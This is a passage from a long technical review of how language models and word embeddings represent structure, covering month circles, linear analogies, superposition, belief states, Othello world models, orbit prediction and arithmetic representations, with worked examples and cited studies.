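The change affected at most 144 of the table's 625 million entries. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the effect of the change stays bounded, so with enough seasonal words the leading eigenvectors hardly move. The limited number of dimensions also matters, because an embedding with as many dimensions as words could store the false zeros, while a shorter one has to rely on patterns that many words share.

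Karkada and colleagues confirmed that the circle comes from the seasonal words. They reproduced it from a table containing only the 12 months and ten seasonal words, again with the month pairs set to chance. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order.

This experiment changed a table of counts, not a language model's training text. Removing sentences that mention two months from the training text might have a different effect, since it would also remove other information.

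### Analogies

Some latent variables have only two values, such as singular or plural. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* that these variables produce parallelograms instead of circles. In the best-known example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

In their model, each word has a list of attributes with values of +1 or −1, and each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. The ratio Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ is then a product with one factor per attribute, so its logarithm, the PMI, is a sum. If a and b are the two words' values for one attribute, that attribute contributes

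δ + η(a + b) + γab

to the sum, where δ, η and γ are constants. The eigenvectors of such a table are simple weighted sums of the attributes plus a constant. Suppose that a₁ is +1 for royal words and a₂ is +1 for female ones. The embedding of a word is then

w = u₀ + a₁u₁ + a₂u₂

for some fixed vectors u₀, u₁ and u₂. "King" minus "man" is 2u₁. Adding "woman", which is u₀ − u₁ + u₂, gives u₀ + u₁ + u₂, the vector for "queen".

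The result is exact only with the logarithm. Without it, the table also has eigenvectors for products such as a₁a₂. This product is −1 for "king", +1 for "man", −1 for "woman" and +1 for "queen", so king − man + woman gives −3 instead of +1. Korchinski and colleagues also found that, on Wikipedia, embeddings based on logarithms complete analogies more accurately than those based on the raw ratios.

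*Analogies Explained* (2019) had already derived the linear relationship from PMI, with explicit error terms, by treating analogies as a kind of paraphrase. Korchinski and colleagues' account also identifies which eigenvectors carry the analogy and how many dimensions it needs. It explains an older finding that analogies persist even when all the pairs that exemplify them, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman", are removed. As with the months, those pairs are a tiny part of the table, and the remaining words still reflect the difference between male and female.

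Real analogies are less tidy. Karkada, Simon and colleagues examined differences such as "went" minus "going" and found that a few leading eigenvectors capture most of what these differences share. Many of these eigenvectors relate to history or change over time. The rest add mostly noise, so an embedding with more dimensions can represent the shared difference less clearly.

A word can have both a season and yes-or-no attributes. Karkada and colleagues proved that if the two affect co-occurrence independently, the eigenvectors separate into a seasonal group and an attribute group, and the seasonal circle remains.

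### From chords to the night sky

Storan and colleagues extended the theory to symmetries other than shifts along a line or around a loop. A symmetry group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a sphere. If applying any transformation in the group to both words of a pair leaves M unchanged, the eigenvectors consist of basic patterns that mathematicians have already worked out for that group, called its "irreducible representations". For shifts around a loop, these are the sine and cosine waves.

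One of their examples is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Music theorists have long known that a pair of these chords can be transformed by moving both up or down by the same interval, or by inversion, which exchanges major and minor. Storan and colleagues averaged the entries of M that should be equal under these transformations, which reduced 300 numbers to 19. The averages still accounted for 82% of the variation in M.

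The leading pattern places chords a fifth (seven semitones) apart next to each other, an arrangement called the circle of fifths. Chords one semitone apart are far from each other because Bach's harmony links chords a fifth apart more closely. This resembles the altered seasons example, in which the slowest wave did not have the largest eigenvalue. The predicted chord positions closely matched the actual embeddings, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 means two vectors point in the same direction).

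The other new example came from language models. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for a map of the night sky in seven open-weight models with 32 to 235 billion weights. They took 85 bright stars, the 88 official constellations and 15 other objects, such as the Andromeda Galaxy, and put each name into 25 prompts like "the closest constellation to X is". None of the prompts mentioned coordinates.

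They reduced the activations at the last token to their first eight principal components and fitted a linear regression to the objects' positions on a sphere. To test it, they left out one object at a time and predicted its position with a regression fitted to the others. In the best layers of all but one of the models, the regression accounted for 65–85% of the variation, and the median error was 12–21°. Random guesses would have a median error of 90°, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10–15°.

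Berdnikov and Liokumovich found no sign in these components of the edge that a flat star chart would have. A flat chart might have produced a similar result, but it would place some stars far apart that are close together in the sky, because they fall on opposite sides of the chart. They also found no consistent relation to the stars' distance from Earth, so the models do not seem to be using a three-dimensional map of space.

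They describe the sphere as the first known curved feature of more than one dimension that does not break down into simpler ones. Someone had probably looked for a sphere in a language model before. In *there is a globe in your llm*, jacob_drori proposed probes for the three-dimensional coordinates of landmarks on Earth, after earlier researchers had predicted the landmarks' latitude and longitude.

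It is unclear what the models use the sphere for. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the exception among the seven, placed more than 70% of the objects within 1° of their true position when asked for their coordinates, so it must have that information in some other form. The other models that reason before answering were similarly accurate.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked whether word co-occurrence could explain the sphere. If the similarity of two objects depends only on the angle between them, Storan and colleagues' theory predicts spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine and cosine waves on a sphere. The three that vary most slowly are the x, y and z coordinates, which form the sphere itself. The next five vary faster, like the ripples in the curve of years. Storan and colleagues found this order in five of the seven models. In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, the slowest harmonics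 matched the true positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when they shuffled the objects.

This analysis used similarities between activations instead of co-occurrence, so it does not show where the sphere came from. The symmetry is also weaker than for the months. Averages by angle accounted for 49% of the variation in similarity, compared with 87% for averages by interval between months.

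Storan and colleagues looked for the cause in text. In 17 million tokens of Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of sky objects had almost no correlation with their positions, because many of the objects' names usually refer to something else. They then searched 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which the correlation was significant, all guides to observing the stars. Embeddings calculated from these four books matched the true positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects.

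Choosing the books by that correlation made a good match more likely, so this is fairly weak evidence. Storan and colleagues' simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would produce a match as good as Mistral's. A large model's training data may well include that much, but they did not examine it.

### What pair counts leave out

When Berdnikov and Liokumovich used general prompts such as "the temperature of X is", the sphere almost disappeared from the first eight components. A word embedding cannot change with the prompt, because it gives "Sirius" the same vector in every sentence. The same limitation affects "May", which is out of place in the circle of months in word embeddings. It is also out of place in Gemma 2 2B when the prompt is only the month's name, but with the prompt "The month of the year is May", it moves closer to its proper place from layer to layer.

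A theory of language models would therefore have to cover whole contexts as well as pairs of words. As a step toward such a theory, *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the matrix approach to next-token prediction and again finds that concepts correspond to principal components of the training statistics.

Pair counts leave out some information. In the four film reviews above, "not" and "bad" each have a PMI of zero with a negative rating, so no embedding based on these pairs could represent that "not bad" is praise. A transformer can learn this because it combines the words before predicting. The theory also doesn't explain the base-10 addition that Llama uses for months, because that addition is a computation on vectors and the theory explains only how the vectors are arranged.

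Another gap is hierarchy. A text has a subject, each paragraph has a narrower one, and both affect which words appear. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych studied this with artificial sequences in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026). Each sequence had one latent variable for the whole sequence and another for each segment, and some tokens depended on both. For comparison, they made sequences with the same surface statistics but no variable for the whole sequence.

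Transformers trained on the hierarchical sequences developed several mechanisms more strongly. These included induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, and function vectors, which summarise the task illustrated by a prompt's examples. In a larger experiment, these mechanisms also developed in a transformer trained on text from a hierarchical artificial grammar and in OLMo-1B, a language model trained on ordinary text, but not in a transformer trained on text generated from n-gram statistics.

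## In what forms do trained models store what they have learned?

At each token position, Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers to carry everything its later layers will use, but a text has far more properties than that. Researchers have proposed several accounts of how models represent so many properties, which differ on the basic unit of storage.

### Features as directions

The simplest account gives every feature its own direction. Let zᵢ be the value of feature i in a text, for example 1 if the text mentions a cat and 0 if it does not. The activation is then a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

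f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

This is one half of the linear representation hypothesis. The other half is that a linear probe can recover each feature, meaning that every feature has a probe vector bᵢ such that bᵢ · f is close to zᵢ. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate the two halves in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*.

The vector that represents a feature and the probe that reads it can point in different directions. Let a_cat be (1, 0) and a_happy be (0.6, 0.8), which are far from perpendicular. The probe b_cat = (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to a_happy, and its dot product with a_cat is 1. A text with a cat value of 2 and a happy value of 1 has the activation (2.6, 0.8). The dot product of b_cat with this activation is 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, which is the cat value. Each probe has to be perpendicular to the other features' vectors, but those vectors need not be perpendicular to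 one another.

Another reason to doubt angles between features as a guide is that multiplying every aᵢ by an invertible matrix changes the angles, but a matching change to the probes cancels the effect, as with the unembedding matrix. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the training objective does not determine these angles, and describes it as surprising that they sometimes reflect meaning reasonably well. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of linear hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same.

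Some definitions of what a direction represents involve its effect on the model's output. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a definition from earlier work in which a direction represents a yes-or-no attribute only if adding it to the activation makes the attribute more probable in the output.

Much of the evidence comes from decoding information from a model's activations. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites probes that recover places and dates, and a single direction that separates true statements from false ones across many subjects. These results do not show that the model builds its activations by adding such directions together, since a regression can also predict a year when the model represents years as points on a curve. Parallelograms in word embeddings, such as the one formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", are better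 evidence of this additive structure.

### Superposition

A space with 2,304 dimensions would hold 2,304 features if each feature's direction were perpendicular to all the others. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed that models store many more features by letting the directions overlap slightly, an idea called superposition. They found that toy networks do this.

For example, three features can be represented in two dimensions by vectors of length 1 placed 120° apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and its own vector serves as its probe.

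| Active features | Probe 1 | Probe 2 | Probe 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, a ReLU removes the negative values and the feature's value is recovered exactly. When two are active, their recovered values are halved, and when all three are active, the vectors cancel and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If each of the three is active in 1% of texts, independently of the others, two or more are active together in about three of every 10,000 texts.

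High-dimensional spaces have much more room for nearly perpendicular directions. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, in size. If we picked a billion directions at random, there would be a more than 99.9% chance that every pair had a cosine similarity between −0.2 and 0.2.

The limit comes from the number of features active at once, because each active feature adds a little interference to every other probe. If 20 features are active, each at a value of 1, and their overlaps are random with a typical size of 0.02, the errors partly cancel and leave a typical error of √20 × 0.02, or about 0.09. But if 20 overlaps of 0.2 all had the same sign, the error would be 4, much larger than a true value of 1.

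Keeping each overlap below ε/k is enough to keep the worst-case error below ε. Overlaps shrink only with the square root of the number of dimensions, so the number of dimensions must grow with k². Garg, Kleinberg and Peng proved that about k² log m dimensions are enough for m features, and that no choice of vectors and linear probes can do much better. Older results show that a non-linear decoder needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the dimensions that linear probes need, but only about doubles the dimensions that the best non-linear decoders need. Giving each probe a bias and an activation function, as a neuron has, makes little difference.

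The theorem shows that a model could compose its activations linearly and still store features that no linear probe can recover accurately, but it does not show that language models do this.

### Features that need more than one dimension

A circular representation of the months needs more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues asked when a feature like this is a single unit and when it is several simpler features plotted together. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts, a and b, that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent in this sense, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), while separate directions for dog breeds would never be active together.

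The circle fails both tests. Its two coordinates are not independent, because when one is at its maximum the other must be zero, and this is true however we rotate the circle. Neither coordinate is zero most of the time, because a straight line crosses a circle at no more than two points.

Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues measured degrees of reducibility with two scores. The first is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other under any rotation. The second is the largest share of points that fit in a thin straight band. They scored 1,000 clusters of directions in GPT-2, which they found with a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary). The clusters for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century all ranked in the top 28.

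They found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and could not tell whether few exist or their method missed them. The scores are also purely statistical and do not show what the model uses. In Mistral 7B, though, the circle of weekdays seems to represent time continuously, because the activation for "very early on Monday" lies nearer to Sunday than the one for "very late on Monday".

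The formula for f changes only slightly for these features. Each feature gets a few perpendicular directions instead of one, and the activation is still a sum.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, give the most detailed account of a model computing with such a feature. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line in text of fixed width. In one example, the limit is 50 characters per line, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs 10 more, including the space before it and the full stop after it. The model has to predict a line break, but its input tokens don't come with their lengths.

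Gurnee and colleagues averaged a model's activations for each number of characters so far, from 1 to 150. The averages followed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. Replacing the average for one count with the average for another, in those six dimensions alone, changed whether the model predicted a line break. A linear regression on the activations after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, but this close fit does not show that the model stores the count along a single direction.

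The curve has two advantages over a line. Spacing 150 counts far enough apart on a line would require some very long vectors, whereas a winding curve keeps them apart at similar lengths. The curve also makes it possible to compare two counts. An attention head scores matches with a dot product, and if the count c and the line width w were single numbers, the score would be proportional to cw, which has no peak where the line ends. Suppose instead that c is at angle αc on a circle and w is at angle αw. If the head first rotates the count by αs, the score is

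cos(α(c + s − w))

This is highest when exactly s characters remain, for any line width.

The real curve has more dimensions, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this. In the residual stream, the vectors for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the head's query and key matrices transform them, the similarity is nearly 1 for counts slightly below the width. A single head can't distinguish every number of characters left, because its score falls on both sides of the peak. For example, one of these heads gives about the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. The model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets, and the sum distinguishes all the values.

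In the last step, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen case without one 91% of the time.

The account also led to a successful prediction. Some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also respond to "@@", which marks positions in lists of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt, without changing the length of the line, drew those heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction.

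### Belief states

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, started from what an ideal predictor would have to keep track of, whereas the accounts above start from what researchers find in a model. They assumed that the text is generated by a hidden Markov process, which moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step.

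One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random bit. Its states are S₀ (about to emit 0), S₁ (about to emit 1) and S_R (about to emit the random bit). A predictor that sees only the bits can at best assign a probability to each state. This list of probabilities, η, is the belief state. When token x arrives, Bayes' rule gives

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

where row i, column j of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process, in state i, emits x and moves to state j.

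Suppose the three states are equally likely at first and the first bit is 0. The process either started in S₀, emitted the 0 and moved to S₁, which has probability 1/3, or started in S_R, emitted the 0 and moved to S₀, which has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing each by their total of 1/2 gives a probability of 2/3 that the process is now in S₁ and 1/3 that it is in S₀.

| Bits seen | S₀ | S₁ | S_R | Probability that the next bit is 0 |
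|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Three of the belief states give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later bits. For example, after 0, 1 and then any bit, the next bit is certain to be 0. A model that merged these states would make worse predictions later, so training on next-token prediction alone should still lead it to distinguish them.

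When a process has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle. For a slightly more complicated process, the points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on text from that process, and a linear regression from its 64-dimensional activations reproduced the fractal. The regression also worked on inputs not used to fit it. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the regression alone did not produce the shape.

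Another test used a process that emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-bit prediction. Distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the transformer's representations of them, compared with 31% for differences in next-bit predictions. No single layer contained the whole arrangement, so the regression needed the activations of all layers together.

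Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformer uses these representations to update its beliefs. A transformer built by hand can solve the exclusive-or task without representing the belief states linearly, so the linear form results from training and is not required by the task.

A larger difficulty is that a belief state over n hidden states needs n − 1 dimensions, and ordinary language would need far more than a model has. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Transformers learn factored representations* how a model could manage with fewer. They ran five three-state processes side by side and merged their outputs into single tokens from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the data showed that a token had five parts. A belief state over all combinations has 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but if the processes are independent, five separate belief states with two dimensions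 each contain the same information.

About 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained transformer's activations, close to the 10 needed for separate belief states. The five parts lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Larger models gave similar results, even though their 480 dimensions left enough room for all 242.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which made the five beliefs depend on one another, so representing them separately loses information. The transformers still reduced their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, though with heavy noise they later used more dimensions. This preference for separate parts would help a language model save space, but the evidence so far comes from small networks and artificial data.

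### Structure built from the prompt

A model can also represent information that it has to infer from the prompt. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) examines prompts like "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa,", to which Gemma 2 27B should answer "Ottawa". The two cities in each pair share a country, which the prompt never names.

To test whether the model represents the country, the researchers copied the output of one pair of attention heads from one prompt into another with a different task. The source prompt might ask for the calling code of a university's country, and the receiving prompt for the capital of a city's country. The model should then output a calling code if the heads carry the answer, or the capital of the university's country if they carry the country. With 20 examples in the prompt, that capital became the model's top answer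 more than 40% of the time, although it normally ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The effect was much weaker with two examples.

In an experiment on continuous quantities, a two-layer transformer was trained on pairs of numbers that differ by a fixed amount k, such as "5, 9. 3, 7." for k = 4. The average activations for different values of k lay in order along a straight line. Moving an activation part of the way along the line made the transformer add an intermediate number.

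Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) showed that a prompt can rearrange a model's representations of words it already knows. They placed 16 unrelated words on a 4 × 4 grid and prompted Llama-3.1-8B with a long random walk between neighbouring words. As the walk went on, the words' average activations formed the same grid. When they put the weekdays on a ring in a scrambled order, the usual circle of weekdays remained in the first two principal components and the new ring appeared in the next two.

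Andy Arditi objected in 2026 that the model need not infer a grid, because induction heads that copy earlier transitions would be enough. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues replied in *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) by testing prompts that mix walks on a grid and a ring. They found the two shapes in perpendicular subspaces and argued that copying would have produced a single blend. But principal components are perpendicular by construction, and on the researchers' measure, the activations fitted the ring slightly less well after a long prompt than after a short one.

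They also transferred late activations from one prompt to another and found that this favoured transitions missing from the receiving prompt. That does not rule out copying either, since the source prompt could have contained those transitions. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) tests this more directly with prompts that leave out some transitions. The model still gave the missing transitions higher logits than moves between words that are not neighbours.

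Even if models infer the grid, they do not always use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) followed the walk with examples of a rule such as "two steps down". Open-weight models with 4 to 27 billion weights got about 40% right on a 4 × 4 grid. Some got more than 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so learning the rule was not the main obstacle.

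Explicit statements also have a stronger effect on the weekdays. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that "the only valid order is: Wednesday, Monday, …". Just before Gemma-31B answered, distances between its activations for the days had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the new order and −0.03 with the usual one. At the weekday's own token, the activations still followed the usual order. This may partly explain why Park and colleagues found the old circle persisted, since they averaged activations at the words themselves. Model size matters too, because the nine-billion-weight Qwen model kept the usual order.

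### Where the accounts conflict

Some of the disagreement is about how to describe the same vectors. A circle of months can be described as 12 overlapping directions or as one two-dimensional feature. Gurnee and colleagues closely reproduced their counting curve from ten learned features, each active over a range of counts. They found the curve simpler to reason about but needed the separate features to discover it.

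The accounts lead to different predictions about overlap. In superposition, overlap results from limited space, so a model with more room should have less overlap. For belief states, two activations are close because the texts before them lead to similar predictions, so extra room should change little. Prieto and colleagues' month vectors moved towards right angles when the networks had more dimensions, whereas the 2026 transformers of Shai and colleagues stayed near ten dimensions although 480 were available. The tasks may explain the difference. Prieto and colleagues' networks had to reproduce the exact words in a passage, which favors keeping the representations of different words apart, while the transformers only had to predict what came next.

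The accounts also differ on sparsity. Superposition relies on most features being inactive, but a belief about a hidden state always has some value, so it would constantly interfere with other features unless it had its own subspace.

In all of these accounts, activations are sums of contributions from low-dimensional subspaces, and linear regression can usually recover the quantities stored there. A successful linear probe is therefore compatible with all of them.

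## Is what they learn a model of the world or a set of shortcuts?

A language model can predict text correctly by tracking the situation the text describes, or by learning many narrow patterns that usually give the same answer. Critics of language models favour the second explanation. According to *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), they think models memorise "surface statistics", or "a long list of correlations that do not reflect a causal model" of whatever produced the text. Beckmann and Queloz, who reject this view, describe a version of it in which a language model merely counts word sequences on an unprecedented scale. By contrast, the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that "LLMs build world models", a claim that *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) examines.

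### What would count as a world model

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts at the first of five positions in a row, and a text that records each of its moves as "left", "right" or "stay". The texts "right" and "right, right, left" both leave the agent at the second position, so anything that can happen after one can happen after the other. The agent's position is the state, a summary of everything in the past that matters for what comes next.

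A model of this world would treat those two texts alike, treat "right" and "right, right" differently, and update the position correctly after every move. It should also use the same position for other tasks, such as working out how far the agent is from the end of the row.

Legal predictions are weak evidence that a network has learned a model of the world. The agent can always stay where it is, so a network that always predicted "stay" would never predict an illegal move, even though it contained no information about the agent's position.

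*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) uses a weaker definition, under which any internal representation is a world model if it is sufficient to reconstruct the state. Because definitions differ, two people can agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether a network has a world model.

### The Othello experiments

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and every trapped disc changes colour. A transcript lists only the squares played, so working out the current board requires tracking every colour change.

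Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on transcripts of 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation cannot explain this, because a network trained without the games that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to recover the contents of each square from the activations. A small neural network probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained transformer. Linear probes misclassified at least 20%.

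In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why linear probes did poorly at identifying a disc's colour. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. A disc is white if either it belongs to the player about to move or Black is about to move, but not both. This is again an exclusive-or, which a linear probe cannot compute. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes classified about 99.6% of squares correctly.

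Both teams also tested whether the network uses its internal representation of the board. Li and colleagues altered the activations so that the probe's output indicated a different disc on one square, then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position over 1,000 positions, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. For another 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can produce, the average was 0.06. A network that relied on remembered positions would have had none that matched these boards. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

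Some of a probe's accuracy could come from simpler information than the board state. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with a baseline that tracks which squares each player has used, and when, but ignores disc flips. The results still support a board representation, most strongly with the "mine" and "yours" labels. Chawla and colleagues cite *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) as a replication with other architectures and training methods, and note that networks trained on chess have similar representations.

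Their own experiments come closer to testing whether a network reuses its representation of the board. They trained small transformers on two games at once, for example ordinary Othello and a variant in which only the two outermost trapped discs flip, so the same moves can lead to different boards. Probe directions from ordinary Othello were nearly as effective at changing the network's moves in the variant as the variant's own directions. In another experiment, the second game was ordinary Othello with scrambled names for the squares. Applying one fixed rotation to the activations, at any layer but the last, made the network predict the right moves under the scrambled names. The network had learned one kind of board representation for both games.

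*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the usual account of the original network, that it first updates an internal board and then uses it to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found this account incomplete. From about the middle of a game, the network often identified the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board. Empty squares are more likely to be legal late in a game, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet changing the internal board in late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors on average. The network seems to have both an internal board and shortcuts that bypass it.

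*Map Users and Mapmakers* concludes that the interventions show that the network uses a representation of the board to predict moves, but that calling this representation a world model does not show any wider understanding. That seems right, since the network learned only to predict moves.

### Good directions from a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model that gives good directions must have learned a map. They took the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan, generated routes through a network of 4,580 intersections, and trained transformers to predict each turn. One set of routes consisted of shortest paths, another of shortest paths after random changes to the length of each street, and a third of random walks.

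The first transformer produced the shortest possible route for 97% of new pairs of start and end points. All three transformers almost always predicted legal turns, and a linear probe could usually identify the current intersection.

The researchers then tested directly whether a transformer tracks the state, which here is the current intersection and the destination. After two routes to the same state, the transformer should allow the same continuations. If a continuation is possible from only one of two states, the transformer should allow it only after routes to that state. They counted a continuation as allowed if the transformer gave each turn in it a probability above 1%. They also forced detours by replacing some of the transformer's turns with other legal ones.

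| Training routes | Intersection found by probe | Same state treated alike | Different states told apart | Valid routes with 1% detours | Valid routes with 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 10% | 20% | 69% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 92% | 5% | 24% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 97% |

Changing one turn in a hundred ruined between a third and a half of the first two transformers' routes, although a probe could find their location more than 90% of the time.

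The third is harder to judge. The map implied by the transformer's routes had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a much more accurate map, so the transformer's mistakes were not just random. But its 50% score comes from a strict test, in which a pair of routes fails if the transformer allows even one continuation after the first route but not after the second. It also reached its destination 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced with random legal ones.

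Much of the difference probably comes from the training data, since shortest paths never include a driver recovering from a wrong turn. More text of the same kind did not help, as the transformer trained on the altered shortest paths did no better than the one trained on the originals, despite having about 14 times as many tokens. The pattern was the same in Othello, where Li and colleagues' network trained on random games passed these tests and their network trained on championship games failed. Ordinary writing is purposeful, like championship games, but far more varied, so we can't infer directly from either result what to expect of a language model.

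### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network uses the right state when it learns a new task. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the transformer further on examples of this force, then searched for a formula that fit its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple nearest-neighbour method,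 the same search found Newton's law all five times.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the data format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the transformer had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly. A linear regression from its embeddings to the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, too low for calculating distances, let alone forces.

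Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers on continuous coordinates, adding some noise to make them robust to their own errors. The result depended on how many past positions the transformer was given. With 100, linear probes recovered the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost exactly (an R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probes recovered the force better than the shape, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force.

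An ellipse also describes an orbit compactly and correctly, and the transformers given more positions made better predictions. So a network that has not learned Newton's law may still have learned something better than a set of shortcuts.

The evidence for force in the other transformers is weaker than it looks. Over a short time Δt, a planet's next position is roughly

2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aΔt²

where rₜ and rₜ₋₁ are its last two positions and a is its acceleration, which is proportional to the force on it. A linear probe could therefore recover the force from the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next one, even if the transformer never calculated force along the way. Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they could not rule this out.

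Vafa and colleagues' results for Othello are also ambiguous. They labelled boards 0 or 1 at random, trained networks further on 100 examples, and checked whether different move orders leading to the same board got the same label. A transformer already trained on Othello did no better than one with random starting weights. The trained transformer tended to merge boards that had the same legal moves. When the new task was to say which colour had more discs, it got 96% right, compared with 75% for the other. A random label has no connection with any particular square, so representing the board square by square does little to help a network predict it. The low score may have more to do with the artificial task than with a missing representation of the board.

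### Arithmetic

Researchers have described how language models add numbers both as a general method and as a set of shortcuts. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues that three mid-sized models represent each number as a point on a helix, which combines a position along a line with angles on several circles. In this account, the models add two numbers by combining their angles. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range, and raise the logits of answers that fit.

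Feucht and colleagues' work on Llama-3.1-8B helps to connect the two. The model represents a sum by its angles on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Suppose, as a simplification, that the sum is 14 and each possible answer n gets the score

Σ cos(2π(n − 14)/T)

where the sum runs over the six periods T.

| Answer | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 50 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
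| 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 15 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 3.06 |
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 3.12 |
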